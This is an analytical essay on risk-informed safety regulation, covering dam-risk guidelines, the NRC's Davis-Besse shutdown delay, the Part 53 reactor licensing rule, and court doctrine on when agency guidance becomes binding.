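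FERC considers risk estimates "little more than index values," but thinks they are useful for ranking dams if teams produce them consistently. The Bureau of Reclamation doesn't expect perfect consistency between teams, so it doesn't set priorities by the numbers alone. It sometimes compares how much risk each repair removes per dollar.

Suppose an agency has $70 million and two dams that each have 0.01 expected deaths per year. A basic repair costs $30 million and lowers a dam's expected deaths to 0.001 per year, while a thorough repair costs $70 million and lowers them to 0.0001. Two basic repairs would leave the dams with a combined 0.002 expected deaths per year, compared with 0.0101 after one thorough repair, and would cost $10 million less.

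The bureau's rule of thumb is that a repaired dam should be about ten times safer than the guideline, which would favor the thorough repair. But the bureau lets engineers stop short of that if going further would more than double the cost and the money could do more good elsewhere. If a law required every repair to reach the stricter level, engineers would not have that option, and the second dam would have to wait.

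The bureau reports that, in its experience, this approach has led to better-supported decisions and spending that matches the threat from each dam. It doesn't report in its guidelines how many of its dams were above the line, how many it has repaired or restricted, or how long the repairs took. USACE has used its guidelines in more than 2,500 safety decisions, but that figure doesn't measure how much safer the dams became.

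### Risk estimates alongside engineering standards

None of the agencies has replaced its engineering standards with risk estimates. FERC's *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines, Chapter 1, Introduction to Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2016) explains that the commission wants risk analysis to supplement the standards. It cites the standards' long history, the shortage of experts in risk analysis, and the need for better ways to estimate uncertainty and for wider public acceptance of the risk criteria. But it acknowledges that the standards deal poorly with some common dangers, including internal erosion, unreliable spillway gates and human error.

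The bureau learned this from Teton Dam in Idaho, which failed in 1976. Late in the design, engineers had decided to dig deep trenches in the rock and fill them with soil, partly to reduce the grout needed to seal the foundation. This put easily eroded soil directly against open cracks. The trenches looked much like ones the bureau had often used, so nobody immediately recognized the danger. The bureau now requires a risk analysis of new designs and modifications.

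The agencies disagree about whether a low risk estimate can justify departing from the standards. The bureau considers it a misuse of risk analysis to remove a standard safety feature just to save money, even if the dam's estimated risk would stay below the line. FERC generally accepts a higher risk than the standards would achieve if the owner can reliably show that the dam meets all the risk guidelines. USACE's *Interim Approach for Risk-Informed Designs for Dam and Levee Projects* (2022) allows designers to use a safety factor below the usual minimum, but they must document and justify any exception and get approval to depart from a mandatory standard.

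FERC's position could save money on an unnecessary upgrade, but the bureau's gives more protection if the estimate is too low.

### What Oroville exposed

In February 2017, the main spillway of Oroville Dam in California broke apart during heavy water releases. The dam did not breach, but officials evacuated more than 180,000 people, and reconstruction cost over $1 billion. Although the Bureau of Reclamation doesn't own Oroville, the accident revealed a gap in the bureau's own method of assessing risk. Its teams had looked only for failures that would release the reservoir, so they would have excluded a failure like Oroville's.

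Suppose a dam has a 1 in 500 chance per year of spillway damage that would cost $1 billion but kill no one. The expected cost is $2 million a year. By comparison, the expected deaths from a dam exactly at the guideline of 0.001 per year amount to only about $9,200 a year at the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. An agency has good reasons to put lives first, but a chart that includes only deaths can leave out a very large financial risk.

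The bureau's 2022 guidelines ask teams to consider incidents that don't involve a breach but would disrupt the public or cause serious economic or environmental damage. Teams place each incident on a grid according to its likelihood and cost, but the grid has no line above which the bureau expects action. Different teams may pick different incidents, which the bureau welcomes because each new team may notice something the last one missed. FERC also considers economic and environmental losses but has no numeric guideline for either.

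According to the Bureau of Reclamation, Oroville's investigators also made a broader objection, that estimating probabilities in this way relies too heavily on "inherently fallible" engineering judgment. The bureau answers that rough estimates are good enough for deciding where to spend money. But such estimates don't help with a failure that no team wrote down.

### Living above the line

The agencies don't make the numbers binding mainly because the estimates are approximate. The bureau says a dam slightly above the guideline is often indistinguishable from one slightly below. FERC says nobody should use the guidelines as "rigid decision-making criteria" to declare a dam safe or unsafe. Its agreement that a risk is tolerable isn't a legal decision and doesn't protect the owner in court. FERC still listed its guidelines as interim in 2026, and its web page *About Risk-Informed Decision Making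 (RIDM)* says the older engineering guidelines will stay in place for the foreseeable future.

Existing dams are also harder to change than new designs. An old dam may have no feasible repair that would bring it below the line, and repairs can themselves be dangerous, for example if a crew has to lower the top of the dam or block its spillway. Because budgets are limited, some dams have to wait even when everyone agrees they need work.

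These reasons explain why an agency might not repair every dam immediately, but they are less convincing as reasons to leave people exposed in the meantime. A dam with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of failure exceeds the guideline by a factor of ten, which is more than the factor of two or three that the bureau expects its decisions to withstand. If the repair takes 15 years, the dam has about a 1.5 percent chance of failing before it is finished. An agency short of money could still lower the reservoir, though farms, cities and power plants would lose water.

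The agencies leave themselves a lot of discretion over this choice. The bureau's priority ratings have no deadlines, and unless a dam could fail soon, senior managers weigh the cost of lowering a reservoir against the short-term benefit. FERC ignores an owner's finances when it judges whether a risk is low enough, but may allow a struggling owner more time.

Under USACE's 2014 regulation, losing a dam's benefits should not override the need to reduce the risk to life. Its 2022 bulletin is more lenient because it allows officials to consider a risk tolerable while they are making progress on reducing it. They judge this from the perspective of the federal interest, not that of the people or community at risk. A family could therefore live for years below a dam whose risk is well above the guideline but officially tolerable. USACE revised the bulletin in August 2025, according to WBDG, an online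 library of federal building standards.

A binding limit would give that family a stronger claim, but it wouldn't give the agency more money for repairs. A narrower rule could apply only to dams whose estimated risk is at least ten times the guideline. Within a year, the agency would have to lower the reservoir or publish its reasons for keeping it full. The agency could still choose which dams to repair first, and small errors in the estimates would matter less because the threshold would be so far above the guideline.

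## Davis-Besse and decisions made under pressure

An official who is allowed to weigh a risk estimate against other evidence can also give in to pressure. In November 2001, NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose owner stood to lose money from an early shutdown. They withdrew the order and let the plant run seven more weeks. After it shut down, workers found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

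### From a deadline to a compromise

At Davis-Besse, 69 metal tubes called nozzles pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, most of them to guide control rods. In early 2001 the operators of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around nozzles instead of along them. If such a crack goes all the way around, the pressure inside the vessel can eject the nozzle and let cooling water escape through the hole.

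That August the NRC asked the owners of the 12 reactors most at risk to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why waiting was safe. The agency's inspector general reconstructed what followed in a 2002 report, reproduced in *Davis-Besse* (Arora, 2013). Staff chose the date to give owners five months to arrange an inspection, which requires a shutdown. They did not base it on any calculation about cracks. The owners of ten reactors met the deadline or agreed to, and the owner of an eleventh got 19 extra days. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refueled the reactor at the end of March.

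The NRC had good reason to suspect cracks, because all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had them. But it had no guidance for deciding when to shut a plant, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an audit for Congress. Staff instead used the five principles meant for license changes. In September they concluded that Davis-Besse met only the first, compliance with current regulations.

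On November 16 the director of the NRC's reactor office sent the draft order to superiors, with a memo calling operation past December 31 without an inspection "unacceptable." On November 27 a senior manager told FirstEnergy's president that the order had reached the commissioners and asked what the company could offer instead. FirstEnergy offered to shut down by February 16, run the reactor slightly cooler to slow any cracking, and dedicate an operator to starting emergency cooling. One NRC official later called the measures "window dressing." NRC staff thought the operator would reduce the risk significantly, but after approving the delay they learned that the operator would also have other duties.

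The next day a dozen or more staff met to discuss the offer, and three voted to issue the order. The manager running the meeting then changed the question to whether anyone expected a nozzle failure or another serious event before February 16. Nobody did, and the NRC dropped the order.

The second question set a much lower standard than the draft order, which had required reasonable assurance that the nozzles were sound. The NRC estimated the chance of losing a nozzle in those seven weeks at about 1 in 500, so people could honestly call a failure unlikely and still think the plant should close.

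### What the inspection found

The cracks were no worse than staff had predicted, but boric acid in the leaking coolant had eaten a pineapple-sized cavity through six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held in the coolant. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had bulged slightly and begun to crack. NRC inspectors concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years.

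In May 2004 the NRC released a preliminary estimate that the lid would have lasted another 2 to 13 months. The strength of the lining was hard to establish. GAO's consultants reported that in laboratory tests on a spare lid with a similar cavity, one lining burst at 2,000 pounds per square inch and another at 2,700. The Davis-Besse reactor had been running at 2,185 pounds per square inch.

A burst lining would have melted the core only if the emergency cooling had also failed. NRC staff later estimated that the chance of core damage during the year before the shutdown was about 6 in 1,000. That estimate included other faults found at the plant, some of them in the emergency cooling. If that risk was spread evenly over the year, the chance of core damage during the seven extra weeks was about 1 in 1,300, roughly 150 times what the NRC had estimated when it agreed to the delay.

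### How the estimate fell below the guideline

The 2001 estimate multiplied the yearly chance of losing a nozzle by the chance that core damage would follow. FirstEnergy and the NRC both used about 1 in 370 for the chance of core damage, but their figures for losing a nozzle were very different. The last two columns of the table show the added core damage frequency (CDF) per million reactor-years, first at the rate while the plant was running and then averaged over a year in which it ran for only seven weeks. The NRC's guideline for license changes is 10 per million reactor-years.

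| Estimate | Nozzle failures per 1,000 reactor-years | Added CDF while running | Averaged over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy | 2.6 | 7 | 0.9 |
| NRC, first calculation | 34 | 92 | 12 |
| NRC, after adjustment | 20 | 54 | 7 |

GAO compared the 54 with the guideline and concluded that the NRC had accepted more risk than its own guidance normally allowed. The NRC replied that this figure was an intermediate step, since nobody had considered letting the plant run for a year (NRC, 2004). It said its estimate was 5 in a million, which it had reached by averaging and then rounding the 7 down.

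The averaging is defensible, although GAO's consultants called it "unusual." Without it, a plant that ran with a fault for one day would get the same score as one that ran with it all year. But averaging can make a short period of high risk look harmless. A separate NRC guideline, for relaxing a plant's technical limits, uses the added probability of core damage without averaging it, and the estimate was ten times that guideline's threshold.

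The adjustment from 34 to 20 deserves more suspicion. Without it, even the averaged figure would have exceeded the guideline. Staff explained in 2004 that they had wanted a best estimate instead of the 75th percentile. But the guideline applies to the mean, and the mean of a lognormal distribution exceeds the 75th percentile when the 95th percentile is more than about nine times the median. Staff had not analyzed the uncertainty, so they could not know whether the adjustment moved their estimate closer to the mean or further from it.

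None of the three estimates included corrosion of the lid. The consultants thought the NRC should have foreseen it, because French regulators had dealt with the problem and an American industry group had published corrosion tests in 1998. A Davis-Besse engineer had also shown the NRC's resident inspector a photograph of rust streaks on the lid. The NRC answered that leaks at the six similar plants had left only dry, harmless crystals, and that it had understood that FirstEnergy had cleaned the lid.

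### Five principles and one number

Two days after the meeting, staff told the commissioners' assistants that the plant did not explicitly meet four of the five principles. According to the inspector general, the only one they were sure it would meet was the fourth, that any increase in risk be small. In September they had thought the plant failed the fourth principle and met the first. The NRC did not write down its reasons until December 2002, when it said the plant had met the first four principles. It did not address the fifth, monitoring, in that assessment, and told GAO in 2004 that monitoring was not relevant to such a short delay. In February 2003, with the benefit of hindsight, an NRC regional office concluded that Davis-Besse had violated all five.

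When staff made the decision, only the principle based on the risk estimate clearly supported it. The other principles were supposed to protect the public if the estimate was wrong, but the procedure did not require anyone to refuse when those principles were not met. Officials disagreed about how much the estimate had mattered. Some told GAO that they had relied on it heavily, while another had ignored it. GAO said it could not judge whether the decision was reasonable because the NRC had kept so few records.

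A fixed requirement also failed. The plant's license allowed no leakage through the nozzles or the lid, and FirstEnergy's own analyses suggested that between one and nine nozzles were leaking. But NRC officials believed they needed proof of a leak to order a shutdown on that ground, and getting proof required shutting the plant down.

The inspector general concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve (2003), replied for the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*. He called four of the five findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading." He argued that the NRC considers costs only once safety is assured, that the experts had agreed unanimously, and that the inspection had proved them right about the cracks. He called it "Monday-morning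 quarterbacking" to blame them for corrosion they didn't know about. He accepted, however, that staff should have recorded their reasons sooner and understood the company's measures better.

Meserve is right that the staff answered the question about cracks well. His point about costs is weaker, because the staff disagreed about whether safety was assured until the manager changed the question. The director of the reactor office told the inspector general that staff should consider a company's costs when they have flexibility and can still maintain safety. Under that policy, a company's costs can decide the outcome whenever officials have room to call the risk acceptable. GAO found no records that could confirm or refute the inspector general's conclusion.

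### Would a binding limit have closed the plant?

Binding limits are meant to resist this kind of pressure, but whether one would have worked here depends on how the law defined it. The table applies four possible limits to the NRC's adjusted estimate, again per million reactor-years. For total risk, it adds the plant's normal CDF, which GAO puts at 40 to 66.

| Binding limit | Result | Outcome |
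|---|---|---|
| Total of 100, averaged over the year | 47 to 73 | Plant stays open |
| Total of 100 at any moment | 94 to 120 | Depends on the figure for normal CDF |
| Increase of 10, averaged over the year | 7 | Plant stays open |
| Increase of 10 at any moment | 54 | Plant closes |

Only the last limit would clearly have closed the plant, and FirstEnergy would have passed even that one with its own estimate of 7. With a shutdown at stake, the company would have fought hard to have its figure accepted. The NRC's staff had lowered their own estimate even though the guideline wasn't binding, so they could easily have settled on a figure below 10.

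A compulsory method like the Dutch one would have prevented the adjustment. But a method written before 2001 would probably have omitted corrosion of the lid, since the NRC's experts weren't thinking about it. The limit could still have closed the plant because of the cracks, and the inspection would then have revealed the cavity by accident, as it did in March.

The NRC pointed out that an inspection in December would have found the same corrosion, so a limit that forced an earlier shutdown would have ended the exposure seven weeks sooner, after at least four years. A limit on calculated risk has no effect until somebody has a reason to recalculate the risk. During those years, rust and boric acid repeatedly clogged filters and air coolers inside the containment, but neither the company nor the NRC traced them to the lid.

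A binding deadline might have worked better than a binding risk limit. The commissioners' assistants asked why running the plant on January 5 would be worse than running it on December 31, and staff had no good answer because the date was arbitrary. Any deadline has this weakness, but officials don't have to defend a legal deadline day by day. To run past it, FirstEnergy would have had to prove that it deserved an exemption. The NRC's August request had also put the burden of proof on the owners, but GAO's consultants found that by November staff believed they had to make the case for closing the plant.

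GAO recommended guidance on shutdowns, not a binding risk limit. The guidance would specify the weight of each safety factor and the quality of evidence required. The NRC declined, saying that its rules covered the vast majority of situations and that its most senior managers should decide the unusual ones.

### When risk assessment tightened the rules

Risk assessment has also led the NRC to demand more of companies. In a station blackout, a plant loses its outside power and its emergency generators at the same time. The older rules were based on a single failure, so they didn't require plants to survive a blackout. Risk assessments, beginning with the Reactor Safety Study, showed that blackouts could account for a large share of the risk of core damage. In 1988 the NRC adopted the station blackout rule, which requires every plant to keep its core cool through a blackout of a specified length.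 The length depends on how many generators the plant has, how reliable they are, how often the plant is likely to lose outside power and how long repairs would take.

The invented plant loses outside power once in 25 years. If its two generators fail together one time in 500 when needed, and the crew fails one time in ten to restore power before the core overheats, blackouts cause 8 core-damage accidents per million years. If larger batteries and a steam-driven pump give the crew several more hours, so that it fails only one time in 50, the rate drops to 1.6 per million years.

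The NRC made this rule in much easier conditions than it faced at Davis-Besse. It had years to study the problem, and no company was losing money each day while it deliberated. It also used the estimates to shape a general requirement, so a plant could not escape the rule by calculating that its own risk was low.

Low risk estimates have also delayed safety improvements. In the early 1980s, analysts calculated that a reactor's emergency shutdown system was very unlikely to fail. According to GAO's consultants, the NRC required improvements only after shutdown failures at the Salem plant in New Jersey in 1983.

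Davis-Besse shows that the five principles don't restrain officials who are free to approve a request that fails most of them. The blackout rule refutes the claim that regulators use risk estimates only to relax requirements. Neither case shows how often discretion leads to bad decisions. The NRC told GAO that it used the same process for about 1,500 licensing decisions a year, and investigators examined the Davis-Besse decision because of the cavity. An auditor could learn more by checking a random sample for how often staff approved a request that missed a guideline or failed another principle, and what happened at those plants afterwards. That would only be possible if staff had recorded their reasons at the time.

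## The dispute over writing numbers into the 2026 reactor rule

The risk guideline that NRC staff consulted over Davis-Besse had no legal force. When the agency wrote licensing rules for a new generation of reactors, its staff proposed making two risk numbers binding, but the commissioners refused. Under the final rule, each applicant proposes its own measure of the plant's overall risk and the level the plant will meet, and the NRC decides whether both are acceptable.

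The NRC wrote its older rules mainly for large water-cooled reactors, and in 2019 Congress directed it to develop rules that would suit any technology. The resulting rule, Part 53 of the NRC's regulations, came more than a year before the deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the commissioners affirmed it on March 25, 2026. Part 53 is optional, so companies can still apply under the older Parts 50 and 52, which Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes as more prescriptive.

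### The limits in the staff's draft

Under the older rules, many fixed requirements provide much of the protection. Part 53 leaves more of the design to the applicant, so the staff wanted a check on the whole plant's safety. Their draft of section 53.220(b) used the figures from the quantitative health objectives (QHOs). For people living nearby, a plant could add no more than 5 in 10 million per year to the risk of prompt death and 2 in a million per year to the risk of fatal cancer.

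Commissioner Caputo, in *Summary of Commissioner Caputo's Substantive Edits to SECY-23-0021*, struck out the paragraph because it would have set "risk-based limits." Caputo cited the commissioners' earlier instruction not to use the safety goals as licensing standards, and their 1995 statement that the goals were not meant for individual plants.

The label "risk-based" only partly describes the draft. A plant that exceeded its numerical limits would have failed for that reason alone, but a plant that met them would still have had to satisfy other requirements, including those on design-basis accidents. The limits therefore resembled the upper limit that the NRC's advisory committee had proposed in 1980.

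Caputo also argued that risk-based regulation conflicts with the NRC's duty to consider the cost of any requirement beyond what adequate protection demands. Suppose a new reactor design would raise the annual cancer risk of each of 50,000 people by 3 in a million, and lowering that increase to 2 in a million would cost $600 million. The change would prevent an average of one death every 20 years, or three over the reactor's 60-year life, at $200 million per death prevented. The draft limit would have required the change, although an ordinary cost-benefit test would almost certainly have rejected it.

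This argument is weaker if the agency weighs the costs of a limit once, when it writes the rule. A commenter thought section 53.220 conflicted with a Supreme Court decision about considering costs, and the NRC later replied that it had already analyzed the rule's costs and benefits.

In March 2024 the commissioners told the staff to drop the QHOs and require a "comprehensive risk metric" instead. They added that the NRC's approval of a metric "is not, by itself, an indicator of adequate protection." They also wanted to let applicants use methods other than a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), according to a comment by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a group that promotes advanced reactors.

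### What applicants must show instead

The final text, eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, requires an applicant's analysis to include comprehensive risk metrics that satisfy "risk performance objectives." The objectives must be acceptable to the NRC and provide "an appropriate level of safety." A metric is what the applicant measures, such as the yearly risk of fatal cancer for someone living nearby, and an objective is the level the plant must meet, such as 2 in a million. When it issued the rule, the NRC named the QHOs as one acceptable choice.

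Once the NRC accepts an objective, the plant has to meet it, so the objective is firmer than the guidelines for license changes. If an applicant proposed 2 in a million and then calculated 2.3, it could not just argue that the excess was small. It would have to improve the design, refine the calculation or persuade the NRC to accept a different objective. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance called the requirement a departure from past practice, because risk metrics had informed the NRC's decisions for decades without being a formal requirement.

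The metric covers only part of the case for a license. The rule has a separate section on design-basis accidents, and another that requires defense in depth, which means the safety analysis may not rely exclusively on a single engineered feature, human action or program.

This test is looser than the single-failure rule in Criterion 17, which the imaginary plant with one generator breaks. Under Part 53, that plant might pass if natural air flow could also keep the core cool, because applicants may count a design's inherent characteristics. If only the generator could cool the core after outside power failed, the plant would probably fail, however low its estimated risk.

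### Arguments over the missing number

The NRC (2026) identified 915 separate comments in the 152 public submissions on the proposed rule. One commenter asked for an "actual number set" for acceptable risk. Another wanted the QHOs in the rule, arguing that human health should come before efficiency. Hybrid Power Technologies, a company that sent dozens of comments, wanted the NRC to delete all of section 53.220, which it considered a "back-door" way to bring the QHOs back. The NRC gave all three much the same answer, that the QHOs are acceptable but applicants may propose something else.

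The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the requirement was subjective and thought this would make it harder for the NRC to ensure that new reactors are about as safe as existing ones. Suppose two companies submit the same design, with an estimated cancer risk of 3 in a million per year. One adopts the QHO as its objective and fails to meet it. The other proposes an objective of 5 in a million and points out that in 1986 the commissioners didn't consider a risk above the QHO necessarily significant. The text of section 53.220 doesn't rule this out, so a reviewer would have to decide whether 5 in a million is an "appropriate level of safety."

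The NRC replied that the rule was clear enough to ensure comparable safety. But its answer didn't identify a minimum that every objective must meet, so protection against a lax objective depends on the reviewer's judgment.

The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that supports nuclear power, also criticized the vagueness, but from the applicant's side. It complained that the NRC had never defined "safe enough" and might therefore hold similar applicants to different standards. Under the older rules, it argued, the agency relied mainly on fixed requirements and compared the outcome with its risk goals. Part 53 is based primarily on risk and requires a measure of the plant's total risk. Breakthrough found it "counterintuitive and incongruent" that a plant could meet an acceptable level of total risk without showing that it was adequately safe, and it wanted meeting that level to be enough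 to show adequate safety.

That would be close to risk-based regulation. Breakthrough also joined two other commenters in asking the NRC to clarify that the metric would not be the sole basis for its decisions, which is hard to reconcile with making the metric sufficient.

The NRC answered that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough." The legal minimum is adequate protection, which the NRC judges from the requirements as a whole. The applicant's metric is only one part of that judgment, and the standard for it is an "appropriate level of safety." A more practical reply is that every risk assessment is incomplete. Another commenter quoted a National Academy of Engineering report warning that advanced reactors will always produce unexpected accident scenarios, and the NRC agreed.

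Breakthrough's prediction that applicants would fall back on the QHOs is more persuasive, because the NRC's existing risk metrics took years of research and several layers of approval, and a company can't easily repeat that process within one license application. The NRC disagreed that the QHOs would become compulsory in practice, but it acknowledged the concern that flexibility may reduce certainty.

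If Breakthrough is right, most plants will have the limit that the commissioners declined to write into law. Companies whose designs can't meet the QHOs will be among those with the strongest reason to propose an alternative. Reviewers would have to distinguish them from companies whose reactors genuinely need a different metric.

After the final rule came out, the Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* called it a "hybrid" that was more risk-informed than earlier rules but still lacked a clear standard for acceptable safety.

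### Why the duty stayed in the rule and the number did not

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's main trade group, and the US Nuclear Industry Council wanted to move even the duty to have a metric out of the rule and into guidance. NEI argued that different reactors need different measures. Operators of conventional reactors might keep using core damage frequency (CDF) and large early release frequency (LERF), while the developer of a microreactor might prefer to show that even its worst accident would do little harm. According to NEI, several microreactor designs have no credible accident that would expose anyone off site to more than 100 rem, a radiation dose that an earlier NRC report treated as the lowest that could cause early death.

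The NRC agreed that applicants should be able to use different approaches but refused to move the requirement to guidance. It called the metric a "foundational element" of the new framework and said the move would reduce certainty. Guidance isn't binding, so an applicant could have argued that it didn't need to measure total risk. The NRC kept a section on defense in depth for a similar reason. The older rules provide it through layers of specific requirements. Without an explicit duty, an applicant under Part 53 might have tried to rely on preventing accidents while doing little to limit their consequences.

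The NRC's technical reasons for leaving out a number apply better to CDF than to the QHOs. In some molten salt reactors the fuel is already liquid, so "core damage" may have no useful meaning. But the QHOs measure deaths, which mean the same thing for every reactor. The case against writing them into the rule therefore depends more on the commissioners' policy, the duty to consider costs and the difficulty of the calculation.

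The last of these is a good reason for flexibility with very small reactors, for which a simple upper bound on the radiation dose may be more reliable than an estimate of cancer deaths. NEI and the Council made the related point that an accurate risk estimate matters less than confidence that the risk is below the acceptable level. The NRC agreed that the distance between the estimate and the objective can help determine how rigorous the analysis has to be. A detailed model would add little if cautious assumptions put a reactor's risk 1,000 times below its objective, but the details could change the result if those assumptions put it only 20 percent below.

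The NRC also removed a less prominent number from the proposed rule. A change to a licensed plant that reduced a safety margin by 25 percent would have required another NRC review. One commenter warned that this would discourage designers from claiming or building in generous margins. A plant with a margin of 8 units, for instance, would need a review after losing 2, even if a similar plant had started with only 6. The NRC accepted that a specific percentage could cause practical problems and decided that the issue was better handled in guidance.

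The NRC has also moved the question of which numbers are acceptable into guidance. In August 2026 it asked for comments by September 21 on a draft guide to metrics and objectives (NRC, *Draft Regulatory Guide*, 2026). A clear minimum in the final guide would address much of what both Breakthrough and the Union of Concerned Scientists objected to, though applicants could still argue for an alternative.

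### Thresholds under Executive Order 14300

In May 2025, before the NRC had finished Part 53, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the agency to revise all its regulations. One provision calls for "determinate and data-backed thresholds" where feasible, so that safety assessments focus on "credible, realistic risks." In July 2026, the NRC responded with a proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. It is 553 pages long, according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026).

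The thresholds would help decide which accidents a plant's safety systems must handle, a choice that has traditionally depended on judgment and on a list for large water-cooled reactors. The NRC proposes two categories, design-basis events and less frequent "beyond design basis" events. The first category would determine which equipment counts as safety-related. For the rarer events, companies could use less conservative analyses and also rely on equipment that is not safety-related. They could drop some events as not credible. Events that already have their own regulations, such as station blackouts, would keep their current treatment.

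The NRC put the thresholds in a draft guide, DG-1454, rather than in the proposed rule because, as with Part 53, it wants applicants to be able to justify a different approach without asking for an exemption. The guide would sort events by qualitative criteria and by how often they are likely to start. The NRC chose this frequency over the frequency of complete accidents because calculating how often complete accidents occur would usually take a full risk assessment, or something like it, which Part 50 doesn't require.

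Suppose the threshold were 1 in 100,000 per year, an invented figure, and analysts expected a certain pipe to break once in 50,000 years. The break would be a design-basis event. If a new study lowered the estimate to once in 200,000 years, the break would move to the less demanding category, even though the pipe had not changed.

How an applicant grouped events would matter too. If it divided the original estimate equally among ten sizes of break, each would happen once in 500,000 years and fall below the threshold. The draft guide covers how to group events as well as how to estimate their frequency, so reviewers would have a basis for objecting.

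The case for such thresholds is good because the traditional list fits new designs poorly and a common test could treat applicants more consistently. The test could also cover events that are frequent in a new type of reactor but missing from the old list. The main weakness is that the estimates are least reliable for rare events, which are likely to fall near the threshold.

The July proposal would let companies rely on small changes in CDF and LERF for two of the criteria in section 50.59, which covers plant changes made without prior NRC approval. This would reverse the NRC's 1999 decision not to let companies use PRA results in evaluations under that section, though the NRC thought then that it might allow them later.

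The section's other criteria would therefore matter more. If the company in the earlier example evaluated the retirement of its steam-driven pump without the NRC, the change might meet the two criteria based on the estimate. The company would then have to rely on the other criteria to recognize that nothing else provides the same defense.

The proposal would also make fixed requirements easier to replace. Applicants could depart from the general design criteria, which include Criterion 17, without requesting an exemption. They could also propose risk-informed or performance-based alternatives to other prescriptive rules. The company with one generator would no longer automatically need an exemption for the missing backup, although the NRC could still reject the design. The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save the agency and industry $1.86 billion before discounting.

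The July rule was still a proposal in late October 2026. On October 22 the NRC announced a different rule, the first major reactor rule it had finalized under the order. That rule lets applicants use test data from reactor demonstration programs run by the Departments of Energy and War, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

The July proposal would move the NRC toward risk-based regulation, but not all the way. No license would depend solely on a number, and applicants could depart from the thresholds in the draft guide. But risk estimates would determine the outcome of more of the steps that lead to a decision, some of them without an NRC reviewer, and there would be fewer fixed requirements to weigh the estimates against.

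Supporters of binding limits would gain little from this shift. They want a ceiling on risk, but the July thresholds mostly let a company do less about an event once its estimated frequency is low enough. If that estimate is too low, the plant may have less protection against the event. A limit on total risk might not reveal the mistake, because the total would usually include the same estimate.

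## Predictability and judicial review when numbers are guidance

Critics of Part 53 complained that the NRC's decisions are hard to foresee without a fixed number for acceptable risk. Such decisions can also be hard to challenge. A company denied approval under a binding limit can contest the calculation, but when the number is only guidance, officials can admit a mistake in it and still deny approval.

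### What US courts ask of an agency

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a court can set aside an agency's decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious." Justice White (1983) wrote for the Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* that, to meet this standard, an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made." Judges may not replace the agency's judgment with their own, but they can overturn a decision if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

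The case concerned a 1977 rule that required new cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts. By 1981 carmakers planned to install the belts in about 99 percent of new cars, and owners could permanently detach most of them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration canceled the rule, saying it could not reliably predict that seatbelt use would rise by even five percentage points. According to a lower court, the rule needed a rise of 13 points to justify its cost.

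The Supreme Court sent the decision back to the agency. The agency still believed airbags worked, but it had never considered requiring airbags alone. Justice White accepted that an agency may act under serious uncertainty, but said it must explain the evidence and can't "merely recite" that uncertainty exists. The carmakers' lawyers offered more reasons in court, but judges consider only the reasons the agency itself gave.

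These principles protect the process more than the outcome. Suppose NRC staff give the invented plant more time for generator repairs because it will keep a portable generator on site. A court can ask whether the staff considered the loss of redundancy and explained why the portable generator makes up for it, but it can't overrule them just because it would have given redundancy more weight.

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action unless a statute limits the agency's discretion. The NRC's decision to drop its order against Davis-Besse was probably such a refusal. A neighbor of the plant would have had little chance of challenging it in court, even though the agency took a year to write down its reasons. A law requiring the NRC to close any plant above a certain risk could have given the neighbor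 grounds to challenge it.

### When guidance binds in practice

To make a binding rule, an agency usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments and answer the serious ones. It can issue guidance without these steps because it is only explaining how it expects to use its discretion. If officials treat guidance as binding, a court can strike it down as a rule made without the proper procedure.

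In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many cases against agencies, found that a set of numeric guidelines were binding rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had published "action levels" for contaminants in food, above which it might take a producer to court. For aflatoxin, a poison produced by mold on corn, the level was 20 parts per billion. Consumer advocates objected that the FDA had set this level without public comment, and the FDA replied that action levels were not binding. The court disagreed, citing the language of the FDA's own regulations among other reasons. According to an H2O casebook, the FDA then kept action levels as nonbinding guidelines for prosecutions and created separate, binding "regulatory limits" through public rulemaking.

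Industry has used the same argument. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (Randolph, 2000), power companies and trade associations challenged Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) guidance on monitoring air pollution. Under the court's test, as quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight (2000), guidance is binding in practice if an agency bases enforcement on it or leads companies to believe that their permits will be invalid unless they comply. The court set the guidance aside. In a passage quoted by NACWA, an association of wastewater utilities, the court complained that agencies can expand a few words in a regulation into hundreds of pages of guidance without any public participation.

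Under these rulings, the more closely officials follow a numeric guideline, the easier it is for companies both to predict their decisions and to argue that the guideline is really a rule. If NRC staff rejected every request that added more than 10 in a million to core damage frequency, without considering the company's arguments, their guideline would look much like the FDA's. Staff can protect the guideline from that challenge by considering each argument and sometimes making an exception, but this makes their decisions slightly less predictable.

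A successful challenge can also leave companies with less certainty than before. When the D.C. Circuit (2003) struck down an EPA directive on outside studies that used human subjects, the agency had to go back to judging each study case by case. It is also hard to predict which guidance a court will strike down. The D.C. Circuit (2019) admitted that "predictable answers have eluded courts and commentators" on how to tell rules from guidance.

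### Three decisions about risk

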